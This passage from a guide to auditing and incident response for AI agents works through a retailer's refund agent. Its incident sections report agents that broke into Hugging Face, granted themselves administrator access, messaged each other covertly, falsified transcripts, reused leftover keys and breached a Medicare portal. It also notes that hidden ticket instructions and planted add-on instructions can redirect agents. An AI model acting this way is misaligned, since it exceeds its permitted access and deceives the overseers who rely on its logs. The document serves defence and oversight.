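### Why an intact log may still be incomplete

A hash chain on its own cannot show that entries are missing from the end of a log. If the three-entry chain loses entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still match, and only somebody who knows that a third entry existed can detect the loss. Ojewale and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated the log, as well as that nobody has altered it.

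This can happen without an attacker. *No Decision Without a Record* describes an agent that asks to refund $450. The decision point allows it, the agent pays, and the database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. After the restart, the chain passes every check, but an auditor can find no record of who authorised the refund.

The paper measured how often this happens in a system designed to prevent it. The system's decision point answers only after the database confirms that the record is on disk. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, the test crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected parts of the system in 13 ways. Every decision that a client received had exactly one record.

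A comparison test used a faster database setting, which confirms each write slightly before it reaches the disk. After five crashes, the log had lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. All five chains still passed verification. The tests ran on a single laptop and did not include a power cut, so they do not give a loss rate for other systems. They do show that one database setting can determine whether a log is complete, and that verifying the chain won't detect the missing entries.

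The log can also contain decisions that the client didn't receive in time. In 287 cases the decision point recorded a decision but the client never got an answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the client's two-second limit. An ALLOW in the log therefore doesn't prove that a payment took place, so the refund's record also needs the outcome reported by the payments service.

The organisation has to choose what happens when the log is unavailable. The tested system can either refuse the action or, by default, let it go ahead and leave a marker that it ran without a decision. Refusing is the right choice for refunds, although it means that a logging fault also stops refunds. An agent that summarises public documents can reasonably continue and leave a marker.

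No setting helps with an action that never reaches the logging system. Aegis, for example, records nothing about a call made outside its client library. The best check is to compare the log with a source that the agents do not write to. Each night the retailer can match the log against the payments service's ledger. Every payment should have one ALLOW, and every ALLOW should have either one payment or a recorded failure. This would reveal lost entries, payments that bypassed the enforcement point, and the second £180 payment from a faulty retry. It works less well for actions such as reading a customer's file, unless the system that stores the file keeps its own access log.

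### Cost

Creating the fingerprints takes almost no time. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports 0.73 microseconds for each entry in its hash-chained log. This probably excludes waiting for the disk to confirm the write, which takes far longer. In *No Decision Without a Record*, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time for each decision at low load. One customer's log could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second before delays became long, because each entry has to wait for the one before it.

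This would limit a large platform but not the retailer, whose agents make about 4,000 calls a day, or one every seven seconds over eight hours. Slow databases are a bigger concern. The test sent 30 requests a second and added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction between the decision point and its database. Only about 12% of the requests sent during the slowdown got a decision. The retailer should therefore keep the primary log close to the enforcement point and send the second copy elsewhere.

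Storage costs depend mostly on how much text the retailer keeps. If the structured record of each call takes 5 kilobytes, 4,000 calls a day produce about 7 gigabytes a year. If the retailer also kept the full text the model received before each call, at perhaps 200 kilobytes per call, the total would be almost 300 gigabytes a year. Much of that text is repeated, because the orchestrator resends the instructions and the ticket on every pass. Storing each text once and referring to it by its fingerprint removes most of the repetition without losing any evidence.

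Selective recording saves more but is riskier. The retailer might keep full details only for tasks that move money, but it can't know at the start of a task whether the agent will propose a refund. If it starts recording only when the agent proposes one, it will miss what the agent read beforehand. It is safer to record everything at first and delete the details early for tasks that ended without a consequential action. Hallam should set the rule for what to delete, because an agent that chooses which records of its own actions to keep could leave out the important ones.

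### Privacy

Privacy is the more serious objection. A complete record of refunds contains customers' names, purchases and complaints, and some complaints mention illness or a death in the family. It also contains every request Dana makes, timed to the second, so a manager could use it to measure how fast she works. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit logs to justify watching workers or users. They recommend storing as little personal text as possible and recording who looks at the log.

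Nian and colleagues respond to both objections that organisations should design better evidence rather than give up on it. They mention redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but acknowledge that they have not worked out which methods protect privacy and still leave enough for an audit. Their proposition about missing fields explains why this is difficult, because redacting a field that a policy needs makes that policy undecidable. The retailer can remove the customer's name and address from the refund's record because none of its refund rules uses them, but it has to keep the order number, which the rules do use.

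Fingerprints can also reveal the text they are meant to hide. A card number has only 10,000 possible four-digit endings, so anyone can compute the fingerprint of each one and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the retailer stores the value separately and restricts access to it.

The same technique helps with deletion, which otherwise conflicts with an append-only log. The retailer can keep the ticket's text outside the chain and put only a fingerprint of it, made with a random value, in the chain. When the text is due for deletion, the retailer erases both it and the random value. The chain still passes verification, and nobody can recover the complaint from it.

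But the investigator can then no longer check the ticket for a hidden instruction, so the retention period limits how long such checks are possible. An operator could reasonably keep the tickets' text, under restricted access, for as long as customers usually take to dispute a refund, and keep the structured record for longer. Where the law sets a period, such as the AI Act's six months for high-risk systems' logs, that takes precedence. For an agent that moves money, the privacy objection justifies recording less text, keeping it for less time and restricting access more tightly, but not leaving out who authorised a payment or how much it was.

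### The Auditability Card for the refund agent

Nian and colleagues propose that every agent system come with an Auditability Card, a one-page disclosure with six questions. Five match the dimensions, and the sixth is about what happens when logs are missing. According to their sample card, Aegis captures only part of the delegation chain and has no built-in way to recover lost logs. A card is the supplier's own statement, so a security team should ask for a sample record to support each answer. The refund agent's card shows how much the retailer would gain over its present log and what would still be missing.

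| Question | With the present log | With the record proposed here |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | The name of the function that service-account-7 called | Every tool call, with its details, decision and outcome |
| Which phases does it cover? | None that an auditor can identify | Proposals, rule checks, holds, approvals, retries, handovers to sub-agents and outcomes |
| Which policies can somebody check from the record? | None of the refund rules | Permission to refund, original card, order and daily limits, and approval by someone other than the requester; not whether the customer deserved the money |
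| What responsibility chain is available? | A shared account | Payments sub-agent, refund agent and Dana, with Ruth Hallam as owner; the model's version rests on the vendor's word |
| What protects the record? | Nothing that would reveal an edit | Append-only storage, a hash chain, signatures from the enforcement point, and an immediate copy that the agents and their administrators cannot change |
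| What happens when logs are missing? | The investigator matches times across several systems | Refunds stop if the enforcement point can't store its decision, and a nightly comparison with the payments ledger finds gaps; the ledger has the amount and card, but not what the agent read |

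## How the controls change with the agent's architecture

The record proposed for the refund agent depends on the retailer running the orchestrator, the enforcement point and the log. With other agents, the organization may not run all three. A coding agent may run on a developer's laptop, and an agent that comes with a software subscription runs on the vendor's servers.

| Arrangement | Who issues the identity | Where to stop an action | Who holds the logs | Where the trail usually breaks | What to build or demand |
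|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with tools, inside the company | The company's directory or cloud platform | Between the agent and its tools | The company, if it has switched on detailed logging | At a shared account, or at a tool call that nobody logged | A separate identity and a log of every tool call |
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | The company, for each sub-agent with its own process | At each handover and each tool | The company, often in a separate log for each agent | At the handover | A handover record that the orchestrator writes |
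| Coding or computer-use agent on an employee's machine | Often nobody, as the agent uses the employee's login | In a sandbox on the machine, and at the servers it reaches | The employee's machine | At the employee's name | A separate login, a sandbox and an immediate copy of the logs |
| Agent hosted by a software vendor | The vendor, though the buyer can issue the credential for its own systems | At the buyer's own systems | The vendor | At the edge of the vendor's service | Contract terms on logs, changes and incidents |
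| Agents of different organisations | Each organisation, for its own agents | At each organisation's own systems | Each organisation, for its own part | Between the organisations | Signed messages and a shared task number |

### One agent inside the company

This arrangement is the easiest to control, because the company can put an enforcement point in front of every tool and keep the whole log. Apart from shared accounts, the most likely gap is the agent's memory. Nian and colleagues point out that when one agent serves several users from shared stored data, material from one user's task can carry over into another's even if no one attacks the system.

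Suppose the refund agent handles a customer's ticket for Dana and saves the note "late deliveries get a full refund", which was true only for that customer. A week later it applies the note to another clerk's ticket. The trace of the second task would not lead back to the first. Each note should therefore include the number of the task that produced it, and each task's log should list the notes the agent read.

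### What Microsoft, Google and AWS log

A company that builds its agent on a cloud platform can get a separate identity for it without setting up SPIFFE itself. Google Cloud gives each agent a SPIFFE identity and a certificate that lasts 24 hours. Google Cloud ties access tokens for its own services to that certificate, so a thief can't use a stolen token elsewhere. When the agent acts for a user, the logs show both the agent's identity and the user's.

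Microsoft bases each agent identity on a template, which it calls a blueprint. One field in the audit log shows whether an identity belongs to an agent, and another links the agent to its blueprint.

AWS offers a gateway that passes agents' calls on to tools. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types*, its audit service automatically records when a gateway is created or deleted, but customers have to switch on logging for the tool calls and pay extra for it. The event history that AWS keeps for 90 days doesn't include these calls.

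Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* describes a similar division. Google always logs the creation of a sandbox or the deletion of a memory. It logs code runs in the sandbox and the agent's retrieval of memories only if the customer enables further logs, so a company that accepts the defaults could show who set up its agent but not what the agent did.

Even full logging may omit important details. AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*, written for a preview version, says that AWS redacts the contents of requests and responses, so the retailer's own enforcement point would have to record the £180. AWS identifies the caller from claims in the access token, including "sub", and advises customers to use a random identifier for "sub" instead of an email address. The retailer would need a list matching these identifiers to clerks, and it should test whether the log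 also includes the "act" claim, which names the agents.

Searching the logs also takes care. Microsoft's agents can appear in any of four sign-in logs. Microsoft Graph is the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data. Its activity log does not separate agents from other callers, so Microsoft tells investigators to join it with the sign-in logs. At AWS, the gateway's errors appear in the response field instead of the usual error fields, so an existing alert for refused access could miss an agent's blocked calls.

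Replacing an agent can also split its record between two identities. On Google's platform, a new copy gets a new identity even if its name, code and configuration are the same, and the old agent's permissions stay in the access policies until someone removes them. Ruth Hallam's registry entry should link the two identities so that the agent's mistakes stay in one record. Before launch, the retailer can check all of this by running one refund in a test system and asking someone who did not build the agent to reconstruct the refund from the logs.

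### Open-source frameworks

A company that builds on open-source code has to supply more of the controls itself. Nian and colleagues report a scan of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner, Agent Audit, comes from their own research group and searches code for known kinds of weakness without running it. It produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them (44%) critical. About 64% concerned tool misuse, in which a tool accepts the model's output without checking it. A refund tool would have this flaw if it pasted text from the model straight into a database command.

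Nian and colleagues use these results as indirect evidence that the projects would be hard to audit. This is partly reasonable, because an attacker who can run commands through an insecure tool may be able to alter the log, and if agents don't authenticate to each other, the log may attribute an action to the wrong one. But the scan didn't measure whether any project's records were complete or protected. A project with a hundred security flaws could still send every tool call to secure outside storage.

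The count is also uncertain, because only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, automatic triage classed 615 of 680 raw findings (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of these arose because OpenClaw is designed to trust its extensions, so the rate may be different for the six projects. Some of the six, such as Generative Agents, which simulates human behaviour, are research code, so their flaws are weak evidence about products that companies use.

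A security team should scan the code it plans to use, then test the logging separately. For each tool, the team can make one call that succeeds, one that is refused and one that fails halfway, and check that the log records the details of all three.

### An orchestrator with sub-agents

When one agent can pass work to another, the audit trail tends to break at the handover. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task or that the system selected the add-on during the run. An investigator would question B's owner and might never look at A.

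The remedy is a record of each handover. When the refund agent passes work to the payments sub-agent, it should contain:

| Field | Value for Dana's refund | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Refund agent, instructions version 9 | Which agent asked |
| Recipient | Payments sub-agent, instructions version 3 | Which agent accepted the work |
| Task | Task 20931, with the text "refund £180 on this order" | Whether the amount came from the caller or the recipient |
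| Token | An identifier for the token, with Dana as subject and the refund agent as actor | What authority came with the request |
| Parent step | Step a1 in trace 4f9a | Where the handover belongs in the sequence |
| Outcome | Paid £180, with the payments service's reference number | Whether the work succeeded, failed or never finished |

The orchestrator should write this record, since agents' own reports are unreliable. As with tool calls, it should write one entry at the start and another at the end.

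The record must allow "unknown" as an outcome for cases where the payments service doesn't respond in time. Recording the payment as "failed" could lead the orchestrator to send a second one, whereas "unknown" signals that it should check the payments ledger first.

### Jobs that no agent in a team has

Handover records cover only jobs that an agent received. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to safety when it isn't clearly anyone's job. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager gave each coder one of eight parts of the work, and the coders could not message each other.

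In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could achieve both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The test set had 28 cases among 100 patients, so a program that met the safety goal had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

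Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models. A security team therefore can't use tests of one agent, or a team's good result on a different task, to predict how a team of agents will behave.

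Srinivasan and colleagues favour diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so they accounted for 84% of the original gap. This is good evidence but not proof of cause, partly because the model that marked the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. On the recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

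Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead had to make sure the finished program was safe and could change any file to fix it. On the sepsis task, this worked with three models and gave mixed results with two. The most reliable remedy combined the lead with a written safety specification from the manager, which brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent.

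The experiments covered only Claude models, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The tasks also forced a choice between two goals, which many business tasks don't, and a single agent's choice is not necessarily the right one. Still, the retailer could give one agent the job of checking the whole case, which is easy enough to try. Otherwise, the refund agent might check the complaint and the sub-agent might check the amount, while neither checks whether the customer has already had a voucher.

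That agent does not need the broad access that the safety lead had in the experiment. It could read the ticket, the order and any vouchers, and hold a refund for a person to review, but it could not issue refunds itself. Hallam would still be accountable for the refunds, whatever the agent's title.

### An agent on an employee's machine

A coding agent runs commands on a developer's computer, and a computer-use agent operates the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Both often work under an employee's login. A website may receive no sign that clicks came from a computer-use agent, so the only evidence of the agent's involvement may be files on the employee's machine that the agent can often edit.

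The OpenClaw scan shows how much such an agent may be able to reach. After triage, 65 findings remained, 31 confirmed and 34 still needing human review. Most (58) concerned exposed credentials, including direct access to the Mac's password store and a setting that allows administrator commands without a password. In one add-on, the scanner found a command that downloads a script from the internet and runs it immediately. The agent's log might contain that command, but nothing the script did afterwards.

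Another add-on included an instruction for the agent to edit a file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. A malicious add-on could use the same method to plant an instruction that takes effect weeks later. The company should keep every version of such files and record the time of each change and the session that made it.

The best place to run the agent is a virtual machine or container with its own login, short-lived credentials and none of the developer's saved passwords. The company can then distinguish the agent's changes from the developer's, and the sandbox can send its logs to outside storage as it writes them. Developers may resist because the agent will sometimes lack a file or password that they have.

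Controls on the servers work even if someone runs the agent outside the sandbox. The company's code repository can block any change that a second person has not approved, whether an agent or a developer wrote it. The payments service can reject requests from a developer's laptop.

### An agent that a vendor hosts

Suppose the retailer replaces its refund agent with one that comes with its ticketing software. The vendor now runs the model, the orchestrator and the logs. The retailer sees only the calls that reach its own systems, so it should keep the refund rule and the enforcement point in front of its payments service. It should also issue the vendor's agent a separate credential that covers only refunds and that the retailer can revoke without the vendor's help.

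This protects the money but does not show what the agent read or which attempts the vendor's software blocked. The vendor may be the only party that receives that information. AWS, for instance, delivers the log of a gateway's tool calls only to the account that owns the gateway. If that is the vendor's account, the retailer gets nothing unless the vendor passes it on, so the contract should require this:

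| Term | What the retailer should ask for |
|---|---|
| Log export | Every tool call, blocked attempt, approval and handover, with the clerk's and agents' identities, sent to the retailer's storage within minutes in a documented format |
| Retention | Logs for as long as customers can dispute a refund, or longer if the law requires it; no deletion while a dispute is open; a full export when the contract ends |
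| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, new standing instructions or a new tool, with time to test it; same-day notice of urgent security fixes; version numbers in every log entry |
| Incident notification | Notice within 24 hours of a suspected incident that affects the agent, with a list of the retailer's affected tasks, even if the cause is still unknown |
| Subcontractors | The same duties for the model's supplier and anyone else who runs part of the service |

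The periods are starting points for negotiation, not legal standards. A vendor may refuse to disclose its standing instructions because competitors could copy them. As a fair compromise, the log can contain a version number and a fingerprint of the instructions while the vendor keeps the text. In a dispute, an independent auditor can read the text and confirm that it matches the fingerprint.

A small buyer may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. Before signing, it can still ask for a sample export of one complete task and check whether the sample has enough detail to investigate a disputed refund. If the sample shows only that "the assistant completed the ticket", the buyer should limit the agent to work that staff can check in the buyer's own systems, such as drafting replies that a clerk sends.

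### Agents of different organisations

Actions are hardest to trace when they start with an agent that the company neither runs nor buys. For example, a customer's shopping agent might ask the retailer's refund agent for £180 back. The two could communicate through the Model Context Protocol or Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* describes these protocols as useful but incomplete, because they do not by themselves settle what one agent may delegate to another or what evidence of compliance each must keep. It also notes that agents describe their abilities in ordinary language, and that these descriptions are neither verified nor binding.

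The retailer should therefore treat a message from an outside agent like the text of a ticket, which can't authorise a payment. A digital signature can show which company's agent sent the request, but not that the customer wanted the refund. The customer can confirm that by logging in to their account with the retailer and granting the agent limited permission.

Each organisation can stop actions only in its own systems and holds only its own logs. According to Nian and colleagues, no one has yet solved the problem of how several parties with partial records could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete record. Until someone does, the two sides can at least make their records easier to match. Each request should include a task number that both sides log, and each operator should sign the messages its agent sends. If the customer's agent later reports that the refund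 agent promised £300, the retailer can ask for the signed message. The signature would settle what the refund agent wrote, though a court might still have to decide whether it bound the retailer.

The retailer can agree terms in advance with a regular partner, such as a courier whose agent reports lost parcels. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* proposes a "delegation contract", which would cover the goals one agent may give another, how far to trust the results and how to revoke the arrangement. The courier's contract could let its agent report lost parcels but not request refunds, and require proof of the last delivery scan within two days. An unknown shopping agent has no such agreement. It should still be able to check an order's status or open a ticket, but any refund request should be subject to the same rule as one from a person.

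## Stopping an agent and reconstructing what it did

Suppose the retailer's refund agent now has its own identity, an enforcement point in front of its tools and a protected log. At 14:05 one afternoon, an hourly comparison with the payments ledger finds a £180 refund with no matching ALLOW. The log may have lost an entry, or someone may have found a way to pay customers without the rule check. The analyst on duty can't tell which, and the agent is still working through tickets. The response has eight steps:

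1. Detect the problem: confirm which agent the alert may concern, open an incident and note the time.
2. Pause the agent by having the enforcement point block all its calls and the orchestrator stop giving it tickets.
3. Revoke its credentials, using the list in its registry entry.
4. Cancel its queued actions and stop its sub-agents.
5. Preserve the evidence before anyone repairs, restarts or deletes anything.
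6. Rebuild the sequence from the original request to the payment.
7. Assign responsibility for the outcome and for each control that failed.
8. Notify the people and organisations affected.

The first four steps should take minutes. A second person can start copying evidence while the analyst revokes credentials, and the first notice to anyone affected should not wait until the retailer has settled who was responsible. Blocking calls at the enforcement point comes first because it takes effect on the agent's next call and destroys no evidence, whereas killing the process could erase anything the agent held in memory but had not yet logged.

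### Deciding to stop

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an alert two weeks earlier that could have led to a shutdown. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cyber security test in which agents were using an internal software store to leave each other messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

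A week later the store broke down under the agents' traffic. This time responders found that the agents had given themselves administrator access. The responders took the store offline, kept its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents had been communicating, or why that mattered, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store.

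OpenAI now expects staff who are paged about a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page. The retailer can set a shorter limit, perhaps five minutes, because clerks can issue refunds by hand while the agent is paused. For an agent that schedules hospital beds, a mistaken pause could do harm, so the owner and the security team should agree on the limit in advance.

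Ruth Hallam, the refund agent's owner, should approve its restart only once the investigator can explain the alert. A working system is not enough to justify a restart, since OpenAI's store was working on 7 July.

Some alerts should come from refused requests. Goli warns that an agent should not quietly treat a blocked request as an instruction to find another route. If an agent is refused a refund and then tries to issue a voucher instead, the analyst should therefore see both attempts in one alert.

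### What survives when the process ends

Ending the agent's process stops the loop that calls the model. It does not recall anything that the loop has already sent out.

Access tokens are the most obvious thing left over after an agent is stopped, because a service may keep accepting them until they expire. The retailer's payment tokens last only a minute, but OpenAI's timeline includes access tokens valid for a year, which its software store issued on 9 July. Some agents also hold a refresh token, which they can use to get new access tokens.

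To revoke an agent's access in an emergency, the security team disables its directory account, blocks its token exchanges, cancels its refresh tokens, removes its workload registration so that its certificate can't be renewed, and replaces any stored keys. The enforcement point must refuse the remaining tokens and certificates until they expire. If the agent may have obtained a key that signs credentials, the team must also replace that key, because anyone who has it can make new credentials that look genuine.

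This happened at OpenAI on 19 July. In a separate test, agents built on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage. They used it to regain administrator access, which did not require the earlier agents to still be running.

Actions can also be waiting in places that the agent's process doesn't control:

- A retry of a slow payment may be due in ten minutes.
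- A £450 refund may be on a team leader's screen, and approving it would still release the money.
- A sub-agent in its own container may continue after its parent has stopped.
- A scheduled job may start a new copy of the agent the next morning.
- A note in the agent's memory may pass a bad instruction to the next run.

The analyst should cancel the first four and quarantine the note. For a payment with an unknown outcome, she should check the ledger first.

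Large clean-ups show why a security team needs an inventory before an incident. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders stopped six workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 parts of the software store that agents had used for messages. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything running on the model family involved, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

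Limits set in advance cap the retailer's losses while its staff work through such a list. If the refund agent has paid £820 by 14:05, the £5,000 daily limit allows only 23 more refunds of £180, however slowly the analyst responds. The limit does not help if payments are bypassing the enforcement point, so the payments service must also be able to refuse the agent.

### Keeping the evidence

An engineer who rebuilds a compromised machine to fix it also deletes evidence, such as the attacker's files, and a routine deletion job may erase the ticket text that the investigator needs. The retailer should suspend deletion jobs as soon as it opens an incident. It should copy the logs, the agent's memory, the queue and the current instructions, record a fingerprint of each copy, and list everyone who handles the copies.

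OpenAI's investigation depended on such copies. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its systems. Its own investigation had also found OpenAI's server name and the same storage account. Three days before finding the credentials, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data.

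### Three incidents compared

The Hugging Face intrusion can be compared with two other incidents from 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past access limits on a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and messages tabled in Australia's parliament. The other took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a cyber security test acted against real people and organisations on the internet. One created fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

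| | Hugging Face | Services Australia | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Over 17,000 events at Hugging Face; agents' transcripts and messages at OpenAI | OpenAI's records of past training and test runs | Network monitoring and the transcripts of 122 runs |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, through AI-assisted monitoring | OpenAI, in a later review of old runs | AISI's security team |
| Start of the activity | First disclosure of production data on 11 July | 19 June, Australian time | 25 July |
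| Detection | In the week of 13 July | By 12 August | 28 July |
| Attribution | 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure | By 12 August, since OpenAI found the incident in its own runs | Soon after the alert, since AISI was running the agents |
| Notice to those affected | 20 July | 10 September | Before publication of the report, which gives no date |

AISI's response was the fastest. Its monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the agents had already been active since 25 July when the alert came. AISI acknowledges that general monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

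After stopping the runs, AISI searched all 122 runs with automated scans and expert review, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. One agent had left public instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and followed them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted.

At Hugging Face, attribution took longer because the evidence was split between two companies. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but did not know whose agents were responsible. The agents' transcripts were at OpenAI, which had not connected them with an attack on anyone else. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before OpenAI came forward.

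In the Medicare incident, OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the agent entered the portal. The delay is usually described as 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September, but that count appears to mix US and Australian dates. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the US, and the email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September Australian time. Investigators who combine logs from several countries can make the same mistake, so all records should use the same time standard.

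OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, partly because of the scale of the review that uncovered it, which covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took at least another 29 days to notify Services Australia. This second delay was a failure of process, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that the company should have handled its response better.

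All three incidents involved agents in training or testing, and in at least two the developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards, so they don't show how often a company's refund agent would behave this way. Unlike Services Australia, AISI also controlled the agents and could see their transcripts. The comparison does show that records are not enough when nobody examines them in time.

### Telling those affected

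OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address for security tips from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. A supplier that knows its agent has entered another organisation's system should phone a named person there, then send a message that reports the entry in its first line. The retailer should list such contacts at its payments company, couriers and model vendor.

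The first notice of an incident has to separate what the sender knows from what it doesn't. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. Two weeks later Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, went further and said that the agent had accessed no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He may well be right, but a review can only find access that shows up in the records it examines.

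Hugging Face handled this better in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 16 July it described the access it had confirmed, said it was still checking for effects on customers and partners, and admitted that it did not know which model the attacker had used. It corrected its account as the evidence improved. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a reconstruction on 27 July added findings about customer content, and a correction on 30 July changed Hugging Face's account of a third party's role. The retailer should expect to issue corrections too, and should date each version.

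### Rebuilding the sequence

*How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between agents, found that neither the volume of records nor their local detail establishes what caused an event. It concludes that reliable attribution needs linked evidence of the authorised task and role, the agent that actually received a message and the route the message took, the first point at which an agent used its authority to act on that message, and the confirmed consequence.

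Suppose a ticket contains a hidden instruction to refund the wrong order. The investigator would first establish that Dana, the support clerk, asked the refund agent to settle that ticket, and then that the agent passed the instruction to the payments sub-agent. The harm begins when the sub-agent uses its permission to pay, and the investigator can confirm the amount in the ledger. If the log doesn't connect the ticket with the sub-agent's call, the investigator can describe both events but can't show that one led to the other.

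People need software to read the record of a long incident. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse 17,000 recorded events from an incident and rebuilt the timeline in hours instead of the days it would normally have expected. Its first attempt failed because commercial models refused to process the attack commands, so it switched to an open model on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. A security team that plans to use a model for investigations should test it on old attack data beforehand.

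The results of the largest published reconstruction are less certain. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read in full, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. Some of the activity was missing from their data.

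Names also confused the investigators, who first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and two agents with the same task had each used a version of it. An orchestrator should give every run a number that the agent can't choose or change. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. That work had no official handover record, but the agents' own messages had survived.

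Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts by making a different command appear in place of the one that ran. All the cases they saw were small. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the agents may have disguised some commands before the system recorded them. The log would then be wrong even though nobody had altered it. An investigator should therefore compare an agent's transcript with the records of the machine that ran the command or received the request.

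The three investigators were independent in that they took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. They did not examine how OpenAI responded to the incident, so the account of the missed alerts relies mainly on OpenAI's own report. OpenAI's report is fairly credible on this point because it embarrasses the company.

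Back at the retailer, the investigator checks the unexplained £180 against the payments service's log and finds that an old script for refunding lost parcels, not the refund agent, made the payment directly through service-account-7. Pausing the agent was still right, because nobody knew that at 14:05. The platform team is responsible for the script that bypassed the rule check, and the security team for the login that should no longer have worked. Hallam can restart the agent once both teams have fixed these problems.

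### When the logs are missing

If the agents' logs are lost, the first place to look is the records of other systems, such as the payments ledger and the email server. These can establish what happened, but often not which agent wrote a sentence or chose a figure. For example, if a customer produces an email that promises £300 and several agents contributed to its text, the email server may show that the retailer sent it but not which agent chose the amount.

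*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which hides an agent's identity in the wording of its text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a score. The method slightly adjusts these scores using the agent's secret key. Readers don't notice the adjustments, but over a long enough passage the agent's choices form a statistical pattern.

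An auditor who holds all the keys can look for these patterns later. For each agent a, the auditor calculates how well each token fits that agent's key, then averages the result over a sliding window of w tokens:

f(t, a) = (x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)) ÷ w

Here t is the position where the window starts, and x is the fit of a single token. The agent with the highest average probably wrote the text in that window. The auditor marks a boundary between two authors where one agent's lead over the others shifts sharply.

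The headline results measure different tasks:

| Task | With the method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Assign each token to the right agent, from the final text alone | 82–87% | 79–84% for the better of two existing watermarking methods |
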